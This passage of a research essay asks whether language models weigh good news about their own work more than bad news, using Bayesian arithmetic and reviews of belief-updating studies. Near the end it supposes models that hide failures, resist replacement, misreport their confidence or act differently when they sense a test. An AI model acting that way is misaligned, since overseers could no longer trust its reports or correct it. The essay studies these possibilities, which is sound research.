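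These learning rates differ from β_F and β_U because they describe changes in an estimated payout, which the researchers inferred from choices. A Bayesian's learning rate also isn't constant. A Bayesian that initially considers every win rate equally likely moves its estimate a third of the way towards the first result, a quarter of the way towards the second, and less each time after that, whether the results are wins or losses. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) showed that fitting constant learning rates to such a learner can make it look biased.

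This can happen, for example, when wins and losses are surprising at different times. On a machine that pays out 75% of the time, wins are most surprising at the start, when the Bayesian is still learning quickly. Losses become more surprising later, when it has almost stopped learning. Over 24 plays, a rough calculation gives an apparent rate of about 0.12 for wins and 0.09 for losses. The bias reverses on a machine that pays less than expected, but a good player soon stops choosing that machine. The bias roughly cancels if someone else plays both machines equally often, as in the second variation. The same artefact could therefore produce all three patterns that Schubert and colleagues found, although it is far too small to explain rates of 0.86 and 0.08.

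It might explain more of a result from Schubert and colleagues, who trained small neural networks to win as much as possible in games of this kind. The networks showed the same three patterns, and Schubert and colleagues concluded that learning more from wins may be rational in these games. But this kind of training tends to produce nearly Bayesian learners, which can look biased when the fitted learning rates are constant.

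Because the fit uses only choices, a habit of staying with the same machine would also look like indifference to losses. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could explain the pattern. An experimenter could test this by asking the model, after each play, for the probability that the machine is one of the higher-paying ones. If the prompt stated that every machine pays out either 25% or 75% of the time, a win and a loss would have likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, and the full regression would apply.

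### Patients who get worse or better

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, measured changes in stated probabilities directly. Using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, they asked models at up to four points during each stay for the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They did this both with and without showing the model its own previous assessment. Showing the main model, Qwen3-8B, that assessment made its later estimates less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. In all eight models they tested, it reduced accuracy more often than it improved it.

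To isolate the effect of new evidence, the researchers kept the patient's earlier condition and the model's earlier assessment fixed and invented the next set of measurements. In the strongest bad news, the patient's breathing rate rose by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation fell by 7 percentage points and extra oxygen increased by 4 litres a minute. The strongest good news reversed these changes. Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning turned off, responded to 4,545 such cases as follows.

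| Strength of the change | Worsening | Improving | Difference in size | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points | 4.8 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 | 12.1 | 0.061 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 | 19.7 | 0.158 |

Changes in percentage points can't show which response was stronger in log-odds, because that also depends on the starting estimates. The next table illustrates this by applying the average changes for strong evidence to two starting points. It is not a reanalysis of the data, since the real patients had many different starting estimates.

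| Starting estimate | After worsening | Move in log-odds | After improvement | Move in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75.2% | +1.96 | 4.5% | −2.22 |
| 50% | 95.2% | +2.99 | 24.5% | −1.13 |

The model would have responded more strongly to the improvement than to the worsening if it had started from 30%. If it had started from 50%, its response to the worsening would have been more than twice as strong as its response to the improvement.

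Zeng and Zhang's adjustment, shown in the last column of the first table, only partly corrects this problem. They divided each rise by the largest possible rise and each fall by the largest possible fall, then subtracted the second fraction from the first. A Bayesian who starts at 30% and receives a signal that is right 75% of the time rises by 26.3 of a possible 70 points if the signal is favourable, or falls by 17.5 of a possible 30 if it is unfavourable. The adjusted difference is −0.21, although the two responses are equally strong. It is +0.21 for a Bayesian who starts at 70%, and zero only for one who starts at 50%.

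The adjusted difference is still informative for patients whose starting estimates were below 50%, where a positive value always means that the estimate moved further in log-odds after the bad news. When Zeng and Zhang divided the cases into four groups by starting estimate, the adjusted difference for strong evidence was 0.324 in the lowest group and between 0.036 and 0.067 in the others. The scale alone therefore probably doesn't explain the stronger response to worsening evidence, at least in the lowest group. In groups that started above 50%, a model that weighs good and bad news equally could produce small positive values.

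Drift is also an unlikely explanation. The model's estimates did not change when it was told there were no new measurements, and they moved by an average of only 0.7 points when the prompt repeated the old ones.

The larger problem is that the good and bad news were matched only in physical units. A fall in oxygen saturation from 95% to 88% may be much stronger evidence about whether a patient needs a ventilator than a rise from 88% to 95%. Saturation also can't exceed 100%, so a patient at 96% could lose 7 points but gain only 4. A Bayesian who knows medicine well might therefore respond more to the worsening measurements too. Researchers could check this by estimating from the hospital records how much more common each change is among patients who later need a ventilator. This would give L for each set of measurements.

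Even with L, the result would concern news that is bad for the patient. The model had no evident stake, unless it prefers patients to recover, in which case it gave more weight to unfavourable news. Medical caution could also explain the result, because missing a deterioration is usually worse than raising a false alarm, and that difference might affect a model's probabilities. A neutral control could use the same numbers to describe a machine that may need a replacement part.

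### Evidence that contradicts an earlier answer

If being right is favourable to a model, the slot-machine result conflicts with that of Kumaran and colleagues, whose models overreacted far more to advice that opposed their answers than to advice that supported them. A third study, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), again suggests a bias towards confirmation. It tested how well models revise conclusions that have exceptions. For instance, a model might learn that birds normally fly and that a certain animal is a bird, and then that this bird is an exception. The actual problems used invented words, so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. After each new fact, the model had to say whether the conclusion still held.

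Sadhu and colleagues compared how accurately models that had just answered "yes" responded to a new fact that supported the conclusion and to one that defeated it. They call the difference in accuracy a measure of confirmation bias, and it was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap. On problems about general rules and their exceptions, it answered correctly after 97.0% of supporting facts but 3.5% of defeating ones.

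However, the correct response to a supporting fact was to repeat the previous answer, while the correct response to a defeating fact was to change it. A model that never changed its answer would score 100% on supporting facts and 0% on defeating facts. Ordinary conservatism can have the same effect. Suppose a model is 90% confident, receives a signal with a strength of 3 and gives every signal a weight of 0.3. A supporting fact raises its confidence to 95.7%. A defeating fact lowers it to 78.5%, when it should fall to 31%. The model answers "yes" both times, so it appears to have a strong confirmation bias even though β_F and β_U are equal.

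Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether each fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion, and the answers support this reading. GPT-5-mini evidently recognised unfavourable evidence but usually failed to act on it. It correctly identified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer only 20.3% of the time. It recognised just 51.3% of the supporting facts as strengthening the conclusion. When the question about strengthening came first, several models recognised far fewer of the defeating facts, and the gap in accuracy usually grew.

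On the problems about rules and exceptions, reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 percentage points to less than 1. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its gap was 67 points on these problems and close to zero on problems about categories and their members.

A fairer comparison would require models to change their answers in both directions. Conversations in *DERELAB* can include facts that restore a defeated conclusion, so researchers could compare how often models correctly switch from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes". That would remove the effect of repeating an earlier answer. It still wouldn't measure A, because models have no obvious reason to favour the conclusion that an invented creature has an invented property.

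### Arguments about moral dilemmas

Wang and Koch (2026) use "asymmetry" in a different sense in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and had them choose a position on a seven-point scale. They then presented an argument for a different position and measured how the probability of each answer changed. In every model, the original position lost more probability than the new one gained. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average loss was 33.5 percentage points and the average gain was 8.9.

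This can happen without any bias. Suppose a model is certain of position 6, reads an argument for position 2 and moves to position 4. The original position has lost all its probability and the recommended one has gained none, although the model has moved halfway towards the recommended position. The comparison measures where the probability went, and neither position is good or bad news for the model. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so the arguments have no known likelihood ratio.

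Most models also moved a smaller share of the way towards distant positions than towards nearby ones. If the unfavourable signals in an experiment were usually further from the model's opinion than the favourable ones, this tendency could look like a preference for good news.

The apparent source of a position also mattered. GPT-4o came to favour a position it had not originally chosen in 91% of cases when Wang and Koch attributed that position to GPT-4o itself, 44% when they attributed it to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. The differences were much smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding rates were 13%, 11% and 8%. Tests should therefore always attribute favourable and unfavourable signals to the same named source.

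### Motivated reasoning and optimism

If language models had absorbed motivated reasoning from human writing, they might respond as people do in political experiments. Pate and colleagues repeated four of these experiments with language models and found that the models did not respond as people had. This is weak evidence that models weigh favourable and unfavourable evidence equally, because the experiments measured support for policies such as drilling for oil, without recording a prior or supplying evidence of known strength.

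Missing answers limited the comparison further. Pate and colleagues excluded a model from an experiment if it failed to provide more than 10% of the required answers in any condition. This removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, including all four for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Of the 22 remaining correlations with the human results, three were positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53. Whether a model answered depended partly on the information it had received, so dropping the missing answers could bias an estimate of A.

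Other studies have found optimism or self-preference without measuring how models update. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 pairs of scenarios with opposite framings. Fourteen leaned towards optimistic forecasts, by as much as 12.2 percentage points for Mistral Large, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models leaned towards pessimism by 5.1 and 7.7 points. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* found that models favoured themselves, their companies and their companies' chief executives. A model with either tendency could still update perfectly. For example, if a model starts at 70% when the evidence justifies 60%, its prior log-odds are 0.44 too high. If it then gives every signal a weight of 1, its log-odds remain 0.44 too high, but A is zero.

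### What the evidence implies about A

The studies found differences in opposite directions. Models learned more from wins than from losses at slot machines, but they reacted more to advice against their answers than to advice supporting them, and more to signs that a patient was getting worse than to signs of improvement. The table shows how each study bears on A.

| Study | What was favourable, and to whom | Strength of good and bad news | What it shows about A | What it leaves open |
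|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Winnings, for the model, as an assigned goal | Not stated to the model | Older models' choices fit a larger response to wins | Whether stated probabilities show it, and how much comes from the fitted equation or from repeated choices |
| Zeng and Zhang | Recovery, for the patient | Matched in physical units only | One small model moved further on bad news, probably in log-odds too for low-risk patients | Whether the bad news was stronger evidence, and whether a stake for the model would matter |
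| Kumaran and colleagues | Being right, if models prefer it | Known and equal | Several models overreacted to opposing advice | The size of A in log-odds, and whether contradiction or bad news was the cause |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Nothing | Logical support or defeat, with no likelihood ratio | Nothing directly, though failure to change an answer can imitate an asymmetry | Whether supporting and defeating facts have different weights |
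| Wang and Koch | Nothing | Unknown | Nothing directly, though distance and source must be equal for both kinds of news | Whether models respond differently to welcome and unwelcome arguments |
| Pate and colleagues | Party positions, for the original human participants | Unknown | No consistent human-like pattern in the models | Whether models favour outcomes that they themselves prefer |
| *OptimismBench* | Good outcomes in general | No new evidence | Most models' forecasts start out too optimistic or too pessimistic | Everything about how they update |

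## Would an asymmetry show that a model is self-serving?

An asymmetry would not show this by itself, because it describes how a model responds to good and bad news without explaining why. Suppose a careful experiment finds that a model gives good news more weight than bad news about its own code, and that the gap is larger than for another model's code. To conclude that the model is self-serving, one also has to accept four claims:

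1. The model prefers its code to work.
2. It has no good reason to trust one kind of news more than the other.
3. It gives good news more weight because the news is good for the model, and not for some other reason.
4. Its stated probabilities match whatever guides its choices.

Preference tests can support the first claim, but the other three need separate evidence. A preference alone isn't enough, since Thaler found that people did not favour good news about matters such as childhood leukaemia.

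### When unequal weights are rational

A perfect Bayesian who doubts the source of the news may have good reason to weigh good and bad news differently. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe someone who trusts a source's stated reliability only to a degree τ, between 0 and 1, and otherwise suspects that the signals arise in some other way:

chance of a signal = τ × stated chance + (1 − τ) × chance under the suspicion

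The person then applies Bayes' rule to these adjusted chances.

Suppose a model is told that a code reviewer is right 75% of the time, but assumes that the reviewer says "good" without checking the code in 20% of reviews and is 75% accurate in the rest. If the code works, the chance of "good" is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 80%. If the code is broken, it is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2, or 40%. The likelihood ratio of "good" is therefore 2 instead of 3. The reviewer says "bad" only after checking the code, so the likelihood ratio of "bad" is still 1/3 (20% for working code against 60% for broken code).

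The table compares this suspicion with two others, for a model that starts at 50%.

| What the reviewer does 20% of the time | After "good" | After "bad" | β_F | β_U | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual (full trust) | 75.0% | 25.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says "good" regardless | 66.7% | 25.0% | 0.63 | 1 | −0.37 |
| Says "bad" regardless | 75.0% | 33.3% | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Tosses a coin | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |

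Language models have reason to suspect both flattery and false criticism, because users can be polite and researchers often test models by contradicting their correct answers. A model that expects the reviewer to say "bad" just 3% of the time regardless of the work's quality would have an asymmetry of about 0.07, as large as the one in the quiz experiment by Mobius and colleagues. A neutral control won't remove this effect if the model expects false criticism mainly of its own work.

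Doubts about how lenient a source is can have a similar effect. Suppose a checker passes 90% of working code and half of broken code, but the model assigns a 20% chance to its being an ordinary checker that is right 75% of the time on both kinds of code. The model's β_F is then 1.12 and its β_U is 0.90. Noor and Yang prove more generally that a person's belief rises on average if the source gives favourable feedback more often than the person's alternative theory predicts, both when the belief is true and when it is false.

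Their theory also suggests a way to detect distrust. Someone who fully trusts the source considers only a signal's likelihood ratio, while someone who has doubts is also more suspicious of a signal if it is rare. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money, which looks more like a scam if it comes from an acquaintance than from a relative, because acquaintances rarely ask.

An experimenter could therefore use a checker that returns no verdict nine times out of ten but is still right 75% of the time when it gives one. If the model responds as though the checker says "bad" 20% of the time regardless of the truth, β_U falls from 0.63 to 0.15, and the asymmetry rises from 0.37 to 0.85. A preference for good news that only changes the two evidence weights would not change the asymmetry. The test assumes that telling the model about the missing verdicts doesn't itself change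 how much it trusts the checker.

### When the distrust is itself self-serving

People's judgements about sources can be biased in their own favour. Bolte and Fan (2022) gave people signals about their performance on an IQ test, some of which might have come from the same source and so repeated the same information. When the signals were identical, people underestimated the chance that they shared a source, and underestimated it more when the signals were good. This difference between good and bad signals disappeared when the signals concerned something irrelevant to people's self-image.

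Hagenbach and Saucet, in *Motivated Skepticism*, had people interpret messages from senders who could choose what to disclose. Compared with a neutral task, people were less sceptical when scepticism would have threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical when it would have flattered them. If a model behaved this way, its β_F would be higher for its own code than for another model's. A model that merely expects false criticism of its own work would have a lower β_U instead, so researchers should compare each weight with its value for another model's code, as well as with the other weight.

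Another approach is to use messages that tell a Bayesian nothing about the source's reliability, as in the earlier experiment where a source that was always right or always wrong said whether the answer was above or below people's median guesses. Thaler (2020) used the same design for political questions in *The Fake News Effect*. About 1,000 Americans rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6), with neutral topics in between. An experimenter could ask a model for its median guess of how many hidden tests its code will pass, then have such a source say "more than you guessed" or "fewer than you guessed". If the model trusts the first message more than the second, the source's reliability can't justify the difference, provided that the guess is the model's median.

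A motive may also affect which explanation of the evidence someone accepts. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), participants saw a ball that could have come from either of two carts, and the same colour could mean different things depending on the cart. Every participant did the task twice, once with equal payments for both possible answers and once with a higher payment if one of them was true. The unequal payment raised belief in the better-paid answer by only 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among the roughly 17% of participants who relied on whichever cart best fitted the ball, and 0.5 points among the majority, who averaged over both carts.

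Similarly, a model might usually consider that a failed test could mean either faulty code or a faulty test, but in a few cases conclude that the test is faulty. Those cases could account for most of the asymmetry.

### Other causes of a favourable asymmetry

A model could show an asymmetry without preferring anything, by imitating the people in its training text who dismiss criticism of their own work. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) shows that the tone of training text can affect unrelated decisions. After further training on invented positive restaurant reviews, a copy of GPT-4o mini chose a risky investment 51% of the time, compared with 42% for a copy trained on negative ones. With financial news, the figures were 59% and 34%. The training gave neither copy an obvious stake in the investment.

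A trained habit of reassurance could also produce an asymmetry. If users rate encouraging answers highly, training may teach a model to soften bad news in general, including bad news about itself.

Deference to the user could produce an asymmetry if the user delivers the good news or seems to hope for it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate deference from ordinary updating by presenting the same case with no opinion, with a third party's opinion and with the user's opinion. They measure deference as the extra movement when the opinion is the user's, and they found it in several models.

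More recent results suggest that much of what looks like deference is a general readiness to accept claims. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four frontier models could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models accepted the claim more often from the user than from a neutral third party, but they accepted it most often, by a wide margin, from an apparently credible source. The user's influence was about the same whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so the models don't seem to have been seeking the user's approval.

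Shapira and colleagues also found that models that resisted users resisted good evidence too. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Instructing models not to defer to users lowered both rates. An experimenter who uses such an instruction to rule out deference may therefore lower b, the mean evidence weight, and so shrink any asymmetry.

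Training may also penalise one kind of error more than another, but a uniform penalty cancels out. Suppose training penalises missed faults so heavily that a model triples the odds it assigns to a fault in every answer. Its prior and posterior log-odds both fall by ln 3, and if δ is 1, the difference between them is still L. An asymmetry can arise if the penalty depends on how the answer changes, for example if training penalises a model more for abandoning a right answer than for keeping a wrong one.

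Finally, the model may suspect that the item is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could make a model behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it infers that nothing real is at stake. A model might also dismiss a failed check as a trick to see whether it gives in to false criticism. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found signs in models' activations of whether they were being tested. These signs were already present in base models and grew stronger during fine-tuning.

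The table gives an observation that would favour each explanation over a self-serving motive.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Use an outcome that only this model has reason to prefer, such as the emoji that its training rewarded | The asymmetry disappears |
| Habit of reassurance | Replace the model's code with the user's | The asymmetry is just as large |
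| Deference to the user | Have the user predict that the code will fail | The asymmetry reverses |
| Unequal penalties | State the cost of each kind of error, then swap the costs | The asymmetry follows the costs |
| Suspicion of a test | Place the same verdicts in realistic work | The asymmetry shrinks |
| Distrust of the source | Make verdicts rarer but equally reliable | The asymmetry grows |

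Telling a model how much worse one error is than the other should work best with capable models. Smolin and Wilder told models that missing a case was between 2 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The strongest models came closest to acting at the probability threshold this ratio implied, while weaker ones responded differently when the same problem appeared as a bet.

Several of these causes could operate at once, so ruling them out one at a time may not be enough. If a motive is involved, the asymmetry should also grow with the stake. In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, researchers varied how relevant a task seemed to people's self-image and concluded that people overweighted good news because they enjoyed believing it. People who received more bad news also played down the task's relevance. An experimenter could check whether a model does the same by asking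 it, after good or bad news, how much the test reveals about its ability.

### Self-serving models without a positive asymmetry

A zero or negative asymmetry doesn't rule out that a model is self-serving either, because training may have taught it to sound modest. Suppose a model's choices reflect weights of 0.90 on good news about itself and 0.80 on bad news, an asymmetry of 0.10. If it has learned to report only 80% of any rise in its confidence, measured in log-odds, its reported weight on good news, β_F, is 0.72. The reported asymmetry is then −0.08, so the model appears to give more weight to bad news, although its choices give more weight to good news.

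A motive could also appear as drift instead of an asymmetry. In the model of motivated reasoning in *The Fake News Effect*, people behave as if every message came with an extra signal in favour of the conclusion they prefer:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + L + φ × (attraction of the conclusion)

Here φ measures how susceptible the person is to motivated reasoning. The regression would assign the extra term to the constant, c′.

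In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) instead assume that people trade the usefulness of a belief against the cost of changing their minds. The simplest version of this trade-off also adds a constant to the Bayesian log-odds. In the theory that Mobius and colleagues proposed for their students, however, the motive changes the weights given to the evidence. Which coefficient reveals a motive therefore depends on the theory, so researchers should decide which theory to test before seeing the data.

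### Do stated probabilities guide choices?

If a model's choices don't depend on the probabilities it reports, an asymmetry in those probabilities may reflect only how the model talks. Yamin, Tang and colleagues devised two tests of whether choices and reported probabilities are connected in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis, which the models could decline to give.

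One test checks whether a model's reported probability omits information the model has about the patient. If it omits nothing, the model's diagnosis should not help predict who is actually ill once the probability is known. The diagnosis did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, so the diagnoses contained information that the reported probabilities lacked. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5.

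The other test checks whether choices shift consistently as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in nine combinations, and only one clearly failed. So for the stronger models, reported probabilities are an imperfect but useful guide to choices.

Researchers could adapt the test for missing information to the code experiment. Among programs that a model rates 70% likely to work, they could check whether its decision to request another test predicts which ones are broken. If the decision predicts this for the model's own code but not for code written by another model, the model's choices reflect bad news about its own work that its reports leave out. But Yamin and colleagues warn that a sophisticated enough model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting.

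A model's choices can be biased even when its stated probabilities are almost perfect. In Zheng's main experiment, eight GPT models, up to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a safe bond and a stock that was either good or bad. Before each choice, the models looked at an unrelated image and described what it brought to mind. Their stated probabilities that the stock was good stayed close to the Bayesian ones whatever the image. But they chose the stock about 17 percentage points more often after the most positive images than after the most negative ones. They also chose the stock too often overall, since the payoffs justified choosing it only when it was more than 80% likely to be good. The more advanced models were less affected.

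A regression on these stated probabilities would have shown little wrong, even though irrelevant pictures affected the models' investment advice. The bias in their choices wasn't self-serving, because the pictures had nothing to do with the models. Researchers should therefore measure the asymmetry in both reports and choices. If it appears only in choices, they should check for effects of tone before inferring a motive.

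### Does "self-serving" require a motive?

One could call a model self-serving just because it consistently weighs evidence in a way that benefits itself or its developer. Atwell and colleagues take this approach to sycophancy. They treat a model's probabilities as behavioural commitments and call a pattern of answers sycophantic regardless of its cause. For someone who relies on a coding agent's review of its own work, inflated confidence does the same harm whether it comes from a motive or from imitation. A behavioural definition also lets researchers test the claim without first establishing what happens inside the model.

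The main objection is that a benefit alone does not show that a model is self-serving. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too low may sell better, but nobody would call the scale self-serving. The benefit is also uncertain, because a model that overrates its code will deliver more faulty programs, which could harm its developer and make the model less likely to remain in use. A pattern that benefits the developer may also reflect the developer's choices in training, in which case "self-serving" would describe the developer better than the model.

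Calling a model "self-serving" also affects what we expect it to do and how we would try to fix it. A model that favours itself because it prefers to succeed might also hide failures or resist replacement. One that reassures everyone would probably do neither, and different training feedback might correct the habit.

Some philosophers reject the sharp distinction between a pattern and a motive. According to interpretationism, which Smolin and Wilder discuss, a system has a desire if assuming that it rationally pursues that desire predicts its actions well enough. A model could then have a motive without any hidden feeling, but one coefficient would not be enough to establish it. The supposed preference for success would have to predict what the model does in new situations, such as whether it requests another test or reports a fault that nobody else has noticed.

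To suggest that a model is self-serving, the asymmetry would also have to hold across the model's different lines of reasoning. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, the line of reasoning a model followed accounted for about half of the variation in its stated probabilities. An asymmetry that appeared in some lines of reasoning and reversed in others would be weak evidence of a motive, even if it were positive on average.

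If a positive asymmetry appears only when the model judges its own work, it is safer to say that the model "favours itself when weighing evidence" than to call it "self-serving". "Self-serving" is reasonable if the asymmetry also matches the model's preferences when the stake changes, appears in its choices and persists in the tests for the other explanations.
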